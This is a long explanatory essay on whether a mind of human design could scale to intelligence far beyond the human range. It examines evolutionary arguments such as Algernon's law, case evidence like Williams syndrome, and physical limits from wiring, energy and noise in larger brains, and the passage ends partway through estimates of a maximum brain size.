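# Can the Human Mind's Design Support Intelligence Far Beyond the Human Range?

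## The hypothesis and the terms it needs

Human intelligence enhancement is the attempt to raise people's mental ability by changing the brain, rather than through schooling or better tools. Most proposals are still speculative. They range from selecting embryos by their genes to running a copy of a brain on a computer. Many of their supporters belong to transhumanism, a movement that favours using technology to take people beyond their present biological limits. The more ambitious proposals usually depend on the assumption that a mind built like a human's will keep getting more able as its brain gets larger or faster. Some writers on the future of intelligence, including some transhumanists, suspect that this assumption is false.

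Their suspicion combines two claims. The capacity claim is that making a brain of human design larger or faster soon stops adding much ability. The stability claim is that a human personality would not keep its sanity, values or recognisable character at far higher ability. People tend to make these claims together, but either could be true without the other. An enlarged brain might keep solving harder problems while its owner became psychotic, in which case the stability claim would be true and the capacity claim false. Or its ability might level off slightly above that of the best living mathematicians while its owner stayed sane and recognisably the same person, which would support only the capacity claim. The claims also need different evidence, since brain sizes and test scores bear on capacity but hardly at all on whether someone would stay sane.

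Both claims concern a mind's design, or architecture. This means its parts, how they are connected and how they learn, but not their size or speed. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2002) gives an idea of how much this covers in a human. *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* counts a hundred billion neurons and a hundred trillion synapses, with 52 anatomically distinct areas of cortex in each hemisphere. It describes the whole as a system of subsystems that depend on one another the way a body depends on its heart.

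He also argues that all people share this machinery. Suppose each of five parts of the eye needed its own gene, and each gene occurred independently in a fifth of the population. Only one person in 3,125 would have a complete eye. Complex machinery is therefore little use until nearly everyone has all of it, and on this view the difference between a slow person and a genius is surface variation on one design. Comparing people can show how well that design runs in different cases, but not what a different design would do.

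Let A(s) be the ability of a brain of size s with the architecture held fixed, where s = 1 for an ordinary human. The capacity claim is that A levels off or declines when s is only a little above 1. There is a matching curve for speed. Any physical design presumably has a limit, so the disagreement is over how soon that limit comes beyond the human level.

The hypothesis also has a strong version and a weak one. The strong version holds that no brain of human design can reach ability far above the human range. The weak version holds that a human brain can get there, but only after so much redesign that its design is no longer human. Both rule out such ability in a brain that still has a human design, but only the weak version allows a person to reach it through a long series of alterations. The weak version is harder to test because a believer could count every successful enhancement as a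 redesign and so never be wrong. The definition of architecture partly guards against this. Doubling the neurons in a region while keeping the same pattern of connections is a change of size, while adding a new kind of memory store is a change of architecture. But extra neurons have to connect to something, so real cases will often involve both.

### Where the idea comes from

No standard paper sets out the hypothesis. Parts of it appear in essays, personal web pages and forum threads from the 1990s on, often as asides in arguments about machine intelligence.

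Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, touched on both halves in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), a talk for a NASA symposium in March 1993. He gave the name "weak superhumanity" to a human-equivalent mind that merely thinks faster. He reserved "strong superhumanity" for something more than speed, because a dog's mind run very fast might never arrive at a human insight. On the other half, he asked, without answering, what fellow-feeling a mind that had grown great enough could have with the soul it started as. He didn't think keeping a mind's capacity fixed would avoid the problem, since after a few thousand years such a mind would look "more like a repeating tape loop than a person". He still thought that amplifying human intelligence was very likely easier than building pure AI, because the hardest development problems are already solved in humans.

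Yudkowsky's contribution starts with *Sites* (1996), a mailing-list announcement dated 18 November that introduced a web page on Algernon's law. This is the rule that a simple change which greatly raises human intelligence probably reduces evolutionary fitness. In *Algernon's Law* (1996), written for people who meant to alter brains, Yudkowsky held that they could get around the rule, though not by accident. A few weeks later, another subscriber to the list objected that improving one area of a complex system nearly always reduces performance in another. In *Re: Singularity-worship* (1996), Yudkowsky replied that he knew this and pointed to his law.

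Two years later, he took the capacity question further in a reply to Max More, a transhumanist philosopher. More was sure that human-level AI would come but doubted that it would lead immediately to drastically superintelligent thinkers. In *Singularity Analysis*, Yudkowsky (1998) first strengthened More's case. He observed that all humans operate at roughly the same level, which might be coincidence but might also mark a universal bottleneck where any mind stalls. He explained such a bottleneck with three quantities: power (raw computing), efficiency (how much intelligence a given amount of power yields) and intelligence itself. When a mind can improve itself, each gain in intelligence brings some gain in efficiency, which produces more intelligence. If those gains shrink towards nothing, the mind stops improving.

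Then he argued the other side. A genetically directed process wires people's brains, so a limit in that process is little evidence about a mind that can rewrite itself. He also thought that giving a mental ability more neurons would improve it considerably, probably up to at least double the usual number, but admitted that this was hard to prove without further experiments. He didn't know whether he could improve without limit if he could reprogram his own neurons, and he expected to cripple himself by accident first. The stability claim appears on the same page, in a scenario he considered unlikely, where people upgrade themselves until nothing of the old personality remains.

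The plainest statement of the hypothesis is a comment in *What if Strong AI is just not possible?*, a LessWrong forum thread about the most likely reasons if human-level AI never arrived. One participant had pointed out that evolution shaped the brain for life as a hunter-gatherer, which is no reason to think it is as good as a brain can be at designing superintelligence. In reply, the commenter supposed that genetic engineering had made the average human 10% smarter than Albert Einstein, and that this turned out to be "as smart as you can get with our brain architecture without developing serious problems". The commenter made this supposition for the sake of argument and gave no evidence for it. The phrase "serious problems" also doesn't specify whether thinking or sanity would fail first.

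### IQ and the three grades

IQ tests give no meaning to "10% smarter than Einstein", because an IQ score is a rank within a population. Test makers give the same problems to a sample of people, put them in order of performance, and fit that order to a bell curve centred at 100. The standard deviation (SD), the usual unit of spread in a population, is set by convention at 15 points. Someone who scores 115 has therefore done better than about 84% of people, and someone who scores 130 better than about 98%. About one person in 740 scores 145 or higher, which is at least three SDs above the average. A score of 150 doesn't mean that someone is 50% smarter than a person who scores 100, just as finishing tenth in a race doesn't mean that a runner was twice as fast as the one who finished twentieth.

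The IQ scale also reaches its limit surprisingly early. On a bell curve, only about one person in 32,000 scores 160 or higher, which is four SDs above the mean, so a sample of a few thousand people will probably include nobody at that level. Adding harder questions doesn't help much, because test makers can't tell what rank a correct answer indicates until they have tested enough people who can answer correctly. At six SDs the figure is one in a billion, or about eight people alive today. At seven SDs it is one in roughly 780 billion, several times the number of humans who have ever lived, so an IQ of 205 describes a rank that no one can hold.

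Tests also have a maximum score. Vinge remarked in 1993 that a person with a PhD and a good computer workstation could probably get full marks on any written intelligence test. He may well have been right, but the score would not have shown whether the pair was slightly or vastly better than a clever person working alone. Any estimate that a possible mind is ten SDs above the mean therefore has to be an extrapolation, for example from genetic effects, and is only as good as its assumptions.

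For minds above the human range, three coarse grades are more honest than a score:

- Within the human range: ability that some person has already shown. Bringing an average child up to the level of a great physicist belongs here, however large the change for that child.
- Just beyond the human range: better than anyone so far, by a margin like those that separate people from one another. The commenter's peak slightly above Einstein is in this grade.
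- Drastically transhuman: as far above the best humans as humans are above chimpanzees, or further.

No numerical threshold separates the second grade from the third, and the lower grade is the safer choice in unclear cases.

Writers disagree about how much of the whole distance the first grade covers. One argument is that the slowest and the sharpest people have almost identical brains, so the human range must be a very narrow band among possible minds. *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, from the AI forecasting research group AI Impacts, sets out this argument and rejects it. If the argument is right, even a perfect study of every genius in history would cover very little of the distance to the third grade.

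### Speed, number and quality

A mind can get better in different ways, and the hypothesis is more plausible for some than for others. The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three of them in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *Superintelligence 5*, a set of notes for a reading group on the book, summarises them. A speed superintelligence does what a human does, only faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds and suits work that can be split into parts. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual tasks that humans in practice can't, though it may be no faster at the ones they can.

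Speed is the easiest to put a figure on. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, a page on the website of the 2025 AI-risk book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, notes that transistors switch billions of times a second, while even the fastest neurons fire about a hundred times. Even if each neural spike took a thousand transistor operations, one after another, a machine could still think 10,000 times faster than a person and finish a century of thought in less than four days. This is an estimate of what physics permits for the signals between neurons. It isn't a forecast for simulated brains, which would also have to work out when each neuron fires.

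A human mind running at anything like that speed would get through a superhuman amount of work without thinking any better. This is awkward for the capacity claim, because its defenders have to hold that some problems can't be solved by any amount of human-level thinking.

Adding more minds brings less than a proportional gain because they have to coordinate. Ten people looking for one fact on the internet will find it only a little sooner than one person would, while one person working ten times as fast will find it in a tenth of the time. In the comments under the reading-group notes, someone who had counted significant advances from four lists claimed that advances per scientist fell by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000. The commenter blamed the organisation of science, and others replied that earlier scientists had already made the easy discoveries. The commenter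 hadn't put the analysis online, and nobody in the exchange had data that could separate the two explanations. I wouldn't rely on the size of the drop, but both explanations are reasons to doubt that ten times as many minds would make ten times as many discoveries.

According to the notes, however, it isn't obvious how to multiply qualitative intelligence by a factor, or how it relates to a measure like IQ. Yet the definition of the third grade uses quality to separate humans from chimpanzees, so the central question for the hypothesis is whether a larger or faster human brain would have better thoughts or only more of them.

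### The routes, and why forecasters care

There are four main proposals for scaling up a human mind. Selecting or editing genes would change which genetic variants a child carries, by choosing among embryos or rewriting their DNA. Implants would connect the brain to electronics, although Vinge warned that just sticking a grid of high-bandwidth receivers into a brain wouldn't be enough. Added tissue would enlarge the brain with extra neurons. Whole brain emulation would be a computer simulation of a particular brain, detailed enough to behave as that brain would.

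These methods test different parts of the hypothesis. Selection among embryos stays closest to the existing design, because it only recombines variants that living people already carry. Implants and added tissue depend on whether a brain can use hardware it didn't evolve with, and Yudkowsky lists the ability to absorb new hardware among the advantages that other kinds of mind could have over the human one. An emulation could begin with the architecture unchanged, and its operators could speed it up or copy it before anyone altered its connections.

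AI forecasters care about the answer because it bears on whether enhanced or emulated humans could rival AI. Bostrom (2009), in *Superintelligence*, a short essay that predates his book, called human brain power arguably the chief rate-limiting factor in the development of civilisation, and whatever first gets well past that limit could determine how fast everything else develops. *If Anyone Builds It* explains that a machine could think far faster, do without sleep, copy itself and trade experiences with its copies, even if the quality of its thinking were no better. An emulated person might have most of these advantages simply by running on a computer. An enhanced biological person would have almost none of them and would need to compete on quality, which the capacity claim predicts they would fail to do. If only the stability claim is true, capable rivals to AI could exist, but after enough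 value drift (a change in what a mind cares about that it did not choose and would not have approved beforehand) they might no longer want what the original people wanted. Even a firm limit on the human design might not rule out rivals to AI, since on Bostrom's account each form of superintelligence could eventually lead to the others. Fast emulations of ordinary people could spend their extra centuries designing a better mind, which need not be human.

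## The evolutionary argument that changed brains work worse

One reason to suspect that human brains don't scale comes from evolutionary theory. The argument goes like this:

1. Natural selection adjusted each part of the brain to work with the other parts as they were.
2. A large change to one part therefore leaves the others adjusted to a brain that no longer exists, and most of them will work worse.
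3. If a simple change could greatly raise intelligence at no cost, mutation would probably have produced it by now and selection would have spread it.
4. So a simple change that greatly raises intelligence probably carries a cost.

The premises support the conclusion in two separate ways. Premises 1 and 2 are about how brains work, and they would apply even to a change that no mutation could make. Premise 3 is about which changes have already had a chance to evolve, and could hold even if the brain's parts hardly depended on one another.

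### Algernon's law

Algernon is the mouse in Daniel Keyes's story *Flowers for Algernon*, in which surgery makes a mouse and then a man highly intelligent, but only temporarily. On his 1996 page, revised in 1999, Yudkowsky derived the law mostly from premise 3. The human brain had grown enormously in a short time, and he supposed that all the major mutations available to it had since occurred, so average intelligence was now rising only slowly. That would put the brain at a local optimum, where any small change makes it worse even if some large change would make it better.

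Premise 1 played a smaller part. Yudkowsky thought the main mechanisms of human thought were too recent for many of them to depend on one another closely enough to hinder further evolution. But he suspected that mental abilities are adjusted to a particular share of the brain's resources. He wanted to enlarge chosen abilities by stimulating the emotions that call on them, but expected an enlarged ability to take neurons from its neighbours, so a person might lose more than they gained. He still favoured the idea because someone with an unprecedented strength and a few blind spots might solve problems nobody else could.

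The strength of premise 3 depends on how fast a useful mutation spreads. In the simplest model, a mutation that raises fitness by a fraction *s* takes about 9.2/*s* generations to go from one person in 10,000 to half the population. (The 9.2 is the natural logarithm of 9,999, the starting ratio of non-carriers to carriers.) *The Wisdom of Nature* (Bostrom and Sandberg, 2008) gives two examples that match this formula. A mutation with a fitness advantage of 0.1% needs 9,200 generations, or 230,000 years, while one with an advantage of 10% needs only 92 generations, or about 2,300 years. A mutation that made people far more intelligent and also gave them many more surviving children should therefore have spread long ago, while one with a tiny benefit might still be spreading. So the law is more plausible for large gains than for small ones, and it allows for gains from removing the many slightly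 harmful mutations that selection hasn't yet eliminated.

Yudkowsky had little evidence from real people. He speculated about dyslexia and manic depression, but the only case he knew in detail was his own, which combined very high test scores with very little mental energy. He later realised that he had compared his scores with those of the wrong school year, and called the statistics worthless. He treated the law as a rule of thumb like Murphy's law, which has many exceptions but is dangerous for engineers to ignore.

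### Parts that evolved together

By 2009, Yudkowsky had made premise 1 central to the argument. He pointed out that each part of the brain evolved with the rest of the brain as its environment. Selection has tested each part over thousands of generations, but always with much the same other parts around it, so the testing doesn't show how that part would perform if the others changed. He took psychosis as a sign that brains tolerate little disturbance. Under the leading hypotheses of the time, a slight imbalance in one or two of the chemicals that carry signals between neurons could make an ordinary student believe that everyone around him was part of a conspiracy.

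He also thought the risks would grow with each alteration, because every change would leave the brain less able to tolerate the next. To use invented numbers, if each alteration had a 90% chance of leaving the brain working, six in a row would succeed about 53% of the time. If the chance instead fell by ten percentage points each time, from 90% for the first alteration to 40% for the sixth, all six would succeed only about 6% of the time.

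These figures assume that nobody can undo a failed change or learn from it. Selection did something like both during human evolution. The brain expanded in many steps, each of which presumably disturbed the parts around it, and the people who left descendants were those whose brains still worked. Premise 2 can therefore mean only that large changes need accompanying adjustments, not that they never work. But a living person who alters their own brain has no population of relatives in which some can fail while others succeed.

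Yudkowsky thought that an AI much more capable than any human could enhance a brain by upgrading one part and adjusting everything that depended on it. But he complained that people who wanted to be a hundred times as smart treated this as a matter of scaling up, when he thought it would take a whole new cognitive architecture. This view is close to the weak version of the hypothesis.

Some readers replied that biological systems are more robust and more modular than he allowed. Surgeons can transplant a kidney, even though humans didn't evolve to receive one, because the organ does a fairly self-contained job. This argument is weaker for the brain. Yudkowsky had noted in the 1990s that old functions such as emotion often have an identifiable location, while recent ones, including most rational thought, usually don't. So modularity may be weakest in the abilities that people most want to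 enhance. A system robust enough to resist accidental disturbance may also resist deliberate improvement.

A better reply is that brains adapt. People with severe brain damage sometimes recover lost abilities by using other brain tissue, so a brain might also reorganise around a modest addition, given a few years. Experiments on animals give some direct evidence on whether it does.

### Williams syndrome as a test case

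Yudkowsky took his main example of a badly proportioned brain, Williams syndrome, from the anthropologist Terrence Deacon. The syndrome occurs when an egg or sperm cell forms without a particular stretch of chromosome 7. Affected children are extremely sociable and show little fear of strangers. They often talk early and well, but have great difficulty with shapes and arithmetic. Deacon observed that the back of their cortex is smaller than usual, while their frontal lobes are roughly normal in size. He inferred that the frontal lobes are too large relative to the rest of the brain, so their signals, including some social emotions, dominate more than they should. Yudkowsky took this as a warning against reasoning that because a larger frontal cortex helped turn apes into humans, an even larger one would take humans further.

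Later findings weaken the example. Behaviorist Book Club's *Neuron density is decreased in the prefrontal cortex in Williams syndrome*, a summary on a site for behaviour analysts, reports that Lew and colleagues counted neurons in brain tissue in 2017 and found a shortage in the prefrontal cortex of people with the syndrome. A frontal lobe can therefore have a normal volume but too few neurons, so its size is a poor guide to the strength of its signals. This doesn't refute Deacon, because the rest of the cortex might have lost even more neurons.

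*Williams Syndrome* (Bownds, 2007), a blog post about a magazine essay by David Dobbs, gives a more specific explanation for the lack of fear. The orbitofrontal cortex, just above the eyes, usually signals to the amygdala, a deep brain structure involved in fear, that a face is angry or dangerous. In Williams syndrome, this pathway is inactive. If that is the cause, the friendliness comes from a missing frontal signal, whereas Deacon's explanation requires frontal signals that are too strong.

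The syndrome has also been used to support almost the opposite conclusion. *Space and language in Williams syndrome* (Landau and Ferrara, 2013) describes a severe spatial impairment alongside strikingly fluent and well-structured language. It reports that this contrast led early on to the idea that a small group of genes could directly target one mental system and leave others alone. On that view, the brain should tolerate changes to a single part quite well. The fluency is also easy to exaggerate. It stands out against the same person's other abilities, but closer linguistic analysis finds grammatical errors, so it isn't a clear case of language beyond the ordinary range.

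Williams syndrome is a poor test of the argument in any case. The brain develops without a set of genes and some of its regions end up too small, so we can infer little from the syndrome about adding tissue to a healthy brain.

Child development offers a milder reason to doubt that more frontal control is always better. Young children are bad at controlling their thoughts and behaviour because the prefrontal cortex takes so long to mature, and Thompson-Schill, Ramscar and Chrysikou (2009) argue in *Cognition without control* that this slow development is an advantage on balance. If they are right, speeding it up could do harm. But their argument concerns timing in childhood, so it doesn't show what a larger frontal cortex would do for an adult.

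### Why evolution hasn't done it already

Bostrom and Sandberg turned premise 3 into a test for particular proposals. For any enhancement, they ask "why have we not already evolved to be that way?" If nobody can answer, the enhancement probably has an important effect that nobody has understood. If someone can, there is one less reason to expect it to fail, though clinical trials might still reveal others.

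Bostrom and Sandberg accept three kinds of answer to this argument. Conditions may have changed since our ancestors lived as hunter-gatherers, so that an old trade-off no longer suits us. People may want something that selection didn't favour. Or evolution may have been unable to produce the change. All three answers appear in some form on Yudkowsky's 1996 page, but Bostrom and Sandberg work them out in much more detail. A brain that uses more energy to do more thinking is a useful example because each answer can be tried on it.

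The best answer to this argument is that conditions have changed since the human brain evolved. The brain makes up about 2% of the body's mass but accounts for about 20% of its energy use, and around 60% in newborns. A brain that needed more energy could have been fatal to a hunter-gatherer who was often short of food, but someone who lives near a supermarket could eat more. Brain size was also limited because a baby's head had to fit through the birth canal, whose width upright walking restricts, but surgeons can now deliver babies by caesarean section. Bostrom and Sandberg therefore approve of hypothetical interventions that would moderately increase brain growth in the womb or slightly prolong it in infancy.

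Part of the case for larger brains is that, among living people, brain size correlates with mental ability. The correlation was 0.33 in the 2008 chapter and about 0.4 in its update, *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge* (Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe, 2021). Squaring these figures shows that brain size accounts statistically for only 11% to 16% of the variation in ability. The correlation also covers only brains within the human range, so we can't use it to predict what a brain of twice the usual size would do.

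The second kind of answer is needed if food doesn't explain why our brains don't use more energy. Perhaps people with such brains would become so absorbed in their work that they had fewer children. Selection would remove them, even though they might be quite content. Bostrom and Sandberg note that people with higher IQs have fewer children in many modern societies, and suggest that this could be a real case of such a mismatch between fitness and well-being. But they insist that anyone who gives this answer needs a plausible idea of how the change would reduce fitness. Knowing only that it would isn't enough, because the unidentified reason could just as well be a serious illness.

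*Nootropics and Algernon's Law*, a 1997 mailing-list post about drugs that are supposed to improve thinking, sets a stricter condition. A loss of interest in reproduction would explain why evolution had not produced such a drug's benefit only if the benefit could not occur without that loss. If the loss was just a side effect of one chemical, evolution could have produced the benefit with a different one.

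The third kind of answer requires engineers to power the brain by some means that evolution lacks. One theoretical design for artificial red blood cells would perform far outside the range of natural ones, and extra oxygen improves performance on some mental tasks. But Bostrom and Sandberg warn that the answer fails if evolution could have produced the same effect another way. A stronger heart or more ordinary red blood cells would presumably bring the brain some extra oxygen, so the artificial cells support this answer only if they deliver more oxygen than living tissue could. Silicon chips connected to neurons are a clearer example, since no organism could have evolved them.

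Evolution can also miss a change because every step towards it is harmful. The human appendix is prone to infection, but a smaller one is even more prone to it, which may be why selection hasn't gradually removed the organ. A surgeon can take it out in one step. Yudkowsky hoped to improve the brain similarly, by combining changes that would each do harm alone but would compensate for one another. Premise 3 doesn't apply to such a package, because evolution would need an extremely long time to assemble it. Premise 2 still applies, because designing the package requires knowing which changes will compensate for which, and nobody yet understands the brain well enough.

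### Trade-offs in attention and memory

Psychologists have put the same evolutionary question to drugs that improve attention or memory. One kind of cost shows up in the very task that the drug is supposed to help with. Concentrating on one approach to a problem is useful until it stops producing results, and then it is better to try something else. Ecologists have a standard way to calculate when an animal should leave one patch of food for another, and it works for trains of thought too. Let F(*t*) be the payoff from spending *t* seconds on one approach, and let *T* be the time it takes to switch. The average payoff per second is F(*t*)/(*t* + *T*), which is highest at the time *t*\* where

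F′(*t*\*) = F(*t*\*)/(*t*\* + *T*).

A person should switch when the current approach is producing no more per second than the overall average. Suppose F(*t*) = 1 − e^(−0.6*t*) and switching takes 5 seconds. The best time to switch is then after about 2.9 seconds, and someone who keeps going for 10 seconds gets about 36% less per second. A drug that made people more focused would make them worse at the task if they were already staying with each approach past the best time to switch.

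Some experiments fit this pattern. In one study, modafinil, a drug that keeps people awake, improved the performance of volunteers with lower IQs but not of those with higher IQs. In another, amphetamines helped weaker performers on a word-association test and hindered stronger ones. This is evidence that attention in able people is already near its best setting. But the volunteers were ordinary people, and the drugs changed their brain chemistry for only a few hours, so the evidence doesn't extend close to the top of the human range, let alone beyond it.

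The other kind of harm is to a different ability. If two abilities share a limited resource and each has diminishing returns, selection will tend to divide the resource so that a little more of it would add the same amount to fitness through either ability. Moving any of it from one ability to the other then loses more than it gains. Near the best division the net loss is tiny, but it grows roughly with the square of the amount moved, so doubling the amount roughly quadruples the loss. Small enhancements of one ability could therefore do almost no net harm while large ones did severe harm, as Algernon's law predicts.

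A famous possible case is Solomon Shereshevskii, whom the Soviet neuropsychologist Alexander Luria studied for many years. His memory seemed to have no limit, but he had trouble recognising faces because he noticed every change of expression. His memory may have caused this trouble, though one case can't rule out coincidence.

Trade-offs like these don't justify the conclusion, drawn by some psychologists, that a mind enhanced across the board is extremely unlikely. They assume that two abilities have to share a fixed resource, but the proposals that matter most for the capacity claim would increase that resource. They also assume that the best way to divide it is the one that left the most descendants, which a mathematician willing to give up some sense of direction has no reason to accept.

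### Scaling every part at once

Premise 2 concerns changing one part of the brain without changing the others. The economist Robin Hanson suggested avoiding this problem by changing all the parts together. He thought that speeding them all up by the same factor should work. He also thought engineers could probably add neurons in the same proportion everywhere and then search for better relative sizes. In his view, premise 3 doesn't rule this out either, because evolution was clearly constrained in how fast the brain's components could run and how many the brain could support.

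The reply is strong when the change is to speed. If a whole brain emulation runs a thousand times faster, its signals still arrive in the same order and at the same relative times, so it is out of step only with the outside world. Brains learn partly from the intervals between events, and a sentence that takes four seconds to say would seem to the emulation to last more than an hour. A simulated environment running at the same speed would solve this. But nobody knows how to speed up all the parts of a living brain uniformly.

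Enlargement is harder, because no way of enlarging a brain keeps everything in proportion. If every region gets twice as many neurons, each neuron can either keep its usual number of connections and reach half as large a share of the brain, or double its connections to reach the same share, which quadruples the total number of connections in the brain. Either option changes how the parts fit together, and extra wiring also takes up space and energy. Hanson's plan to search among different relative sizes partly allows for this, since it treats the first enlarged brain as a starting point. He doesn't say how many failed brains the search would involve.

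### A cost without a ceiling

Even if every premise is true, the argument only shows that a simple change that greatly increases intelligence has a drawback. On premise 3, the drawback is fewer descendants under ancestral conditions. A change could halve the number of children someone has while doubling their ability to prove theorems. On premise 2, the drawback is that the mind works worse in some way. That might mean lost sanity or shifting goals, which would support the stability claim more than the capacity claim. Neither premise implies a brain size at which ability stops rising. If the brain is at a local optimum, small changes would make it worse, but very different designs could still be better.

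For some abilities, there is little reason to presume that improving them would reduce fitness. Bostrom and colleagues point out that selection has had little chance to act on formal mathematics or reading, because both are so recent. They wouldn't be surprised if fairly minor changes to the brain greatly improved these abilities, perhaps while weakening the sense of smell or the ability to navigate by landmarks.

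People who cite Algernon's law often don't make clear how much they are claiming. As mariven complains in *What is Algernon's Law?*, some treat it as strict and others as a loose guideline, and some extend it from intelligence to every kind of biological enhancement. The loose version is reasonable. Anyone who proposes a simple change with a huge benefit should be able to explain why most people don't already have it, and should expect the change to cause trouble if they can't. The strict version, that evolution has already taken human intelligence about as far as it can go, doesn't follow from the argument. To show that intelligence has a ceiling, and not just that raising it has drawbacks, a defender of the capacity claim would need some reason why extra neurons or speed must stop helping even with every other part of the brain readjusted to match.

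## Models of the physical and processing limits of a brain

One physical reason extra neurons might stop helping is that communication between neurons gets harder as a brain grows, however well its parts match. The science writer Douglas Fox collected much of the evidence in *The Limits of Intelligence* (Scientific American, 2011).

Neurons send signals along fibres called axons. The cell bodies and their short local fibres make up the grey matter, much of which lies in a folded outer sheet, the cortex. Long axons run beneath this sheet and make up the white matter. Many are coated in myelin, a fatty insulation that speeds up signals.

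As a brain grows, its neurons move further apart, so the axons between them must be longer and signals take longer to arrive. Thicker axons carry signals faster, which can offset some of the delay. But they also take up more space, which pushes the grey matter further apart and lengthens the axons again. Fox's example is the corpus callosum, the bundle of axons that joins the two halves of the brain. If it grew fast enough to keep the halves equally well connected without extra delay, it would push them so far apart that any gain in performance would disappear.

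### Doubling the grey matter

Zhang and Sejnowski (2000), in *A universal scaling law between gray matter and white matter*, put a figure on the growth of the wiring. They found that across mammals the volume of white matter, *W*, increases faster than the volume of grey matter, *G*. With both in cubic centimetres, their formula is

W = 0.166 × G^1.23.

The exponent can be explained by assuming that every square centimetre of cortex sends the same number of axons into the white matter, and that their average thickness is the same in brains of all sizes. The volume of white matter is then proportional to the area of the cortex multiplied by the average length of an axon. If the cortex were equally thick in all brains, its area would increase in proportion to *G* and axon length in proportion to the cube root of *G*, which gives an exponent of 4/3. But the cortex is slightly thicker in larger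 brains, so its area increases a little more slowly than its volume, and the exponent falls to about 1.23.

A human brain has a volume of about 1,400 cm³, roughly half of it cortical grey matter. The table shows what the formula implies if the grey matter doubles.

| | Human brain | Grey matter doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Grey matter | 700 cm³ | 1,400 cm³ |
| White matter | 525 cm³ | 1,230 cm³ |
| White matter as a share of the two | 43% | 47% |
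| Signal delay at unchanged speed | 100 | 126 |

Doubling the grey matter increases white matter by a factor of 2^1.23, or about 2.35. If the brain keeps its shape, distances grow with the cube root of its volume, so exactly doubling the volume would increase the delay by 26%. Since grey and white matter together more than double, the delay increases by 29%.

Cancelling a 26% increase in delay requires signals to travel 26% faster. According to *Global and regional brain metabolic scaling and its functional consequences* (2007), signal speed in cortical circuits is proportional to the square root of axon diameter. The axons would therefore have to be 59% thicker, and each would take up about 3.2 times as much space, including its extra length. The square-root rule applies to axons without myelin. In axons with myelin, speed is roughly proportional to diameter, so they would need to be only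 26% thicker and each would take up twice as much space. If each neuron kept its usual number of axons, there would also be twice as many axons, so the white matter would quadruple.

Real brains don't enlarge their wiring this much. An increase of 2.35 times is too small even for twice as many axons of the old thickness, which would need 2.52 times the volume once they were 26% longer. Larger brains must therefore have proportionally fewer connections, longer delays, or both. Karbowski (2003), in *How does connectivity between cortical areas depend on brain size?*, calculated that the chance of a connection between any two cortical neurons is about 170 times lower in a human than in a rat. By his formula, doubling the grey matter would reduce that chance by another 43%.

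Brains don't need every neuron to connect directly to every other one. Karbowski found that the chance of a connection between two areas of cortex changes little, if at all, with brain size. Hofman (2014), in *Evolution of the human brain*, estimated that each small processing unit in the human cortex connects to about a thousand others, so a signal can get from one unit to another in about two steps. But Puxeddu, Faskowitz and colleagues (2024), in *Relation of connectome topology to brain volume across 103 mammalian species*, mapped the brain wiring of 201 animals from scans and found that in larger brains, groups of closely connected regions were more compact and the distance between two regions had a greater effect on how efficiently they could communicate.

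### How far to trust the example

The estimate for white matter doesn't depend much on which exponent we use. Bush and Allman (2003), in *The Scaling of White Matter to Gray Matter in Cerebellum and Neocortex*, obtained 1.28 from 45 species, while Puxeddu and colleagues obtained 1.16. With these exponents, doubling the grey matter multiplies the white matter by 2.2 to 2.4.

The bigger problem is that all these figures come from comparing species. Each species had a long time to adapt to its brain size, so the formula describes brains that work and can't predict what would happen to a person whose cortex doubled. It also measures volume, though ability presumably depends on the number of neurons. In *Different scaling of white matter volume, cortical connectivity, and gyrification*, Ventura-Antunes, Mota and Herculano-Houzel (2013) found that white matter volume grew with grey matter volume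 at similar rates in rodents (an exponent of 1.25) and primates (1.18). But twice as many cortical neurons came with four times the white matter in rodents and only slightly more than twice in primates. Humans are primates, so they may need much less extra white matter than a rule for all mammals suggests, though the primate data didn't include humans.

A delay of 26% is also small in absolute terms. Hofman cites a finding that the fastest axons cross the cortex in one to five milliseconds, so their extra delay would be at most 1.3 milliseconds. Slower axons would have a longer delay. The delay might disrupt processes that depend on exact timing, but it would hardly be noticeable in a train of thought that lasts several seconds. There is some evidence that communication speed affects ability within the human range. Fox describes a 2009 experiment on 29 healthy people in which those with the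 fastest and most direct communication between brain areas had the best working memory (the few items a mind can hold and manipulate at once). A correlation in 29 people only weakly supports a limit on brains twice as large.

### Energy, heat and noise

Larger brains also need more energy, though less than in proportion to their size. *Global and regional brain metabolic scaling* gives an exponent of about 0.85 for the cortex, so doubling the cortex's size would increase its energy use by about 80%. The human brain uses about 15 watts. If the whole brain followed the same rule, doubling its size would take about 12 more watts, or 250 kilocalories a day, which is less than many sandwiches contain. Wild animals can't get extra calories as easily. Scientific American's *The Physical Limits to Genius*, a later version of Fox's article, reports that great apes must forage for up to eight hours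 a day, and that the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel thinks humans could get enough energy for their brains only because they learned to cook.

All this energy ends up as heat. Blood carries most of it away, so a larger brain would need faster blood flow or cooler blood. Hofman thinks the heart and blood vessels could evolve to provide this. He cites theoretical work suggesting that heat and energy alone are unlikely to limit the human brain until it is at least ten times its present size.

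Heat could also limit how thin the brain's fibres can be. After a neuron fires, molecular pumps in its surface push sodium back out. Thin fibres have more surface for the same volume, so a brain full of very thin fibres would need more pumping and produce more heat. Karbowski (2009), in *Thermodynamic constraints on neural dimensions, firing rates, brain temperature and size*, calculated how thin fibres could get before the brain overheated. At normal firing rates, the limit was at most a tenth of the average fibre's thickness in real brains. His model included only the heat from these pumps, which produce most of the total.

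Noise is a tighter limit. A neuron fires when tiny valves in its surface, called ion channels, let charged atoms through. Heat alone can open a channel by accident. This hardly matters in a thick axon, where many channels have to open together to start a signal, but in a very thin one a single accidental opening may be enough. The neuroscientist Simon Laughlin and his colleagues calculated that axons become "impossibly noisy" at a diameter of about 150 to 200 nanometres. Fox reports that the brain's thinnest axons probably already produce about six false signals a second, and that slightly thinner ones would produce more than a hundred. The exact threshold is uncertain, since Karbowski gives 100 nanometres for the thinnest axons observed. The average axon in a mouse's cortex is about 300 nanometres thick, and Karbowski expects much the same in humans. So a brain can't solve its wiring problem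 by making all its axons a tenth as thick, though it can still grow.

Fox's experts didn't claim a firm ceiling. Laughlin doubted that brain function has a hard limit like the speed of light, and expected only diminishing returns as more resources go into the brain.

### Estimates of a maximum size

Hofman argued that the human brain would reach its greatest processing capacity at about 3,500 cm³, two and a half times its present size, and would become less efficient beyond that.

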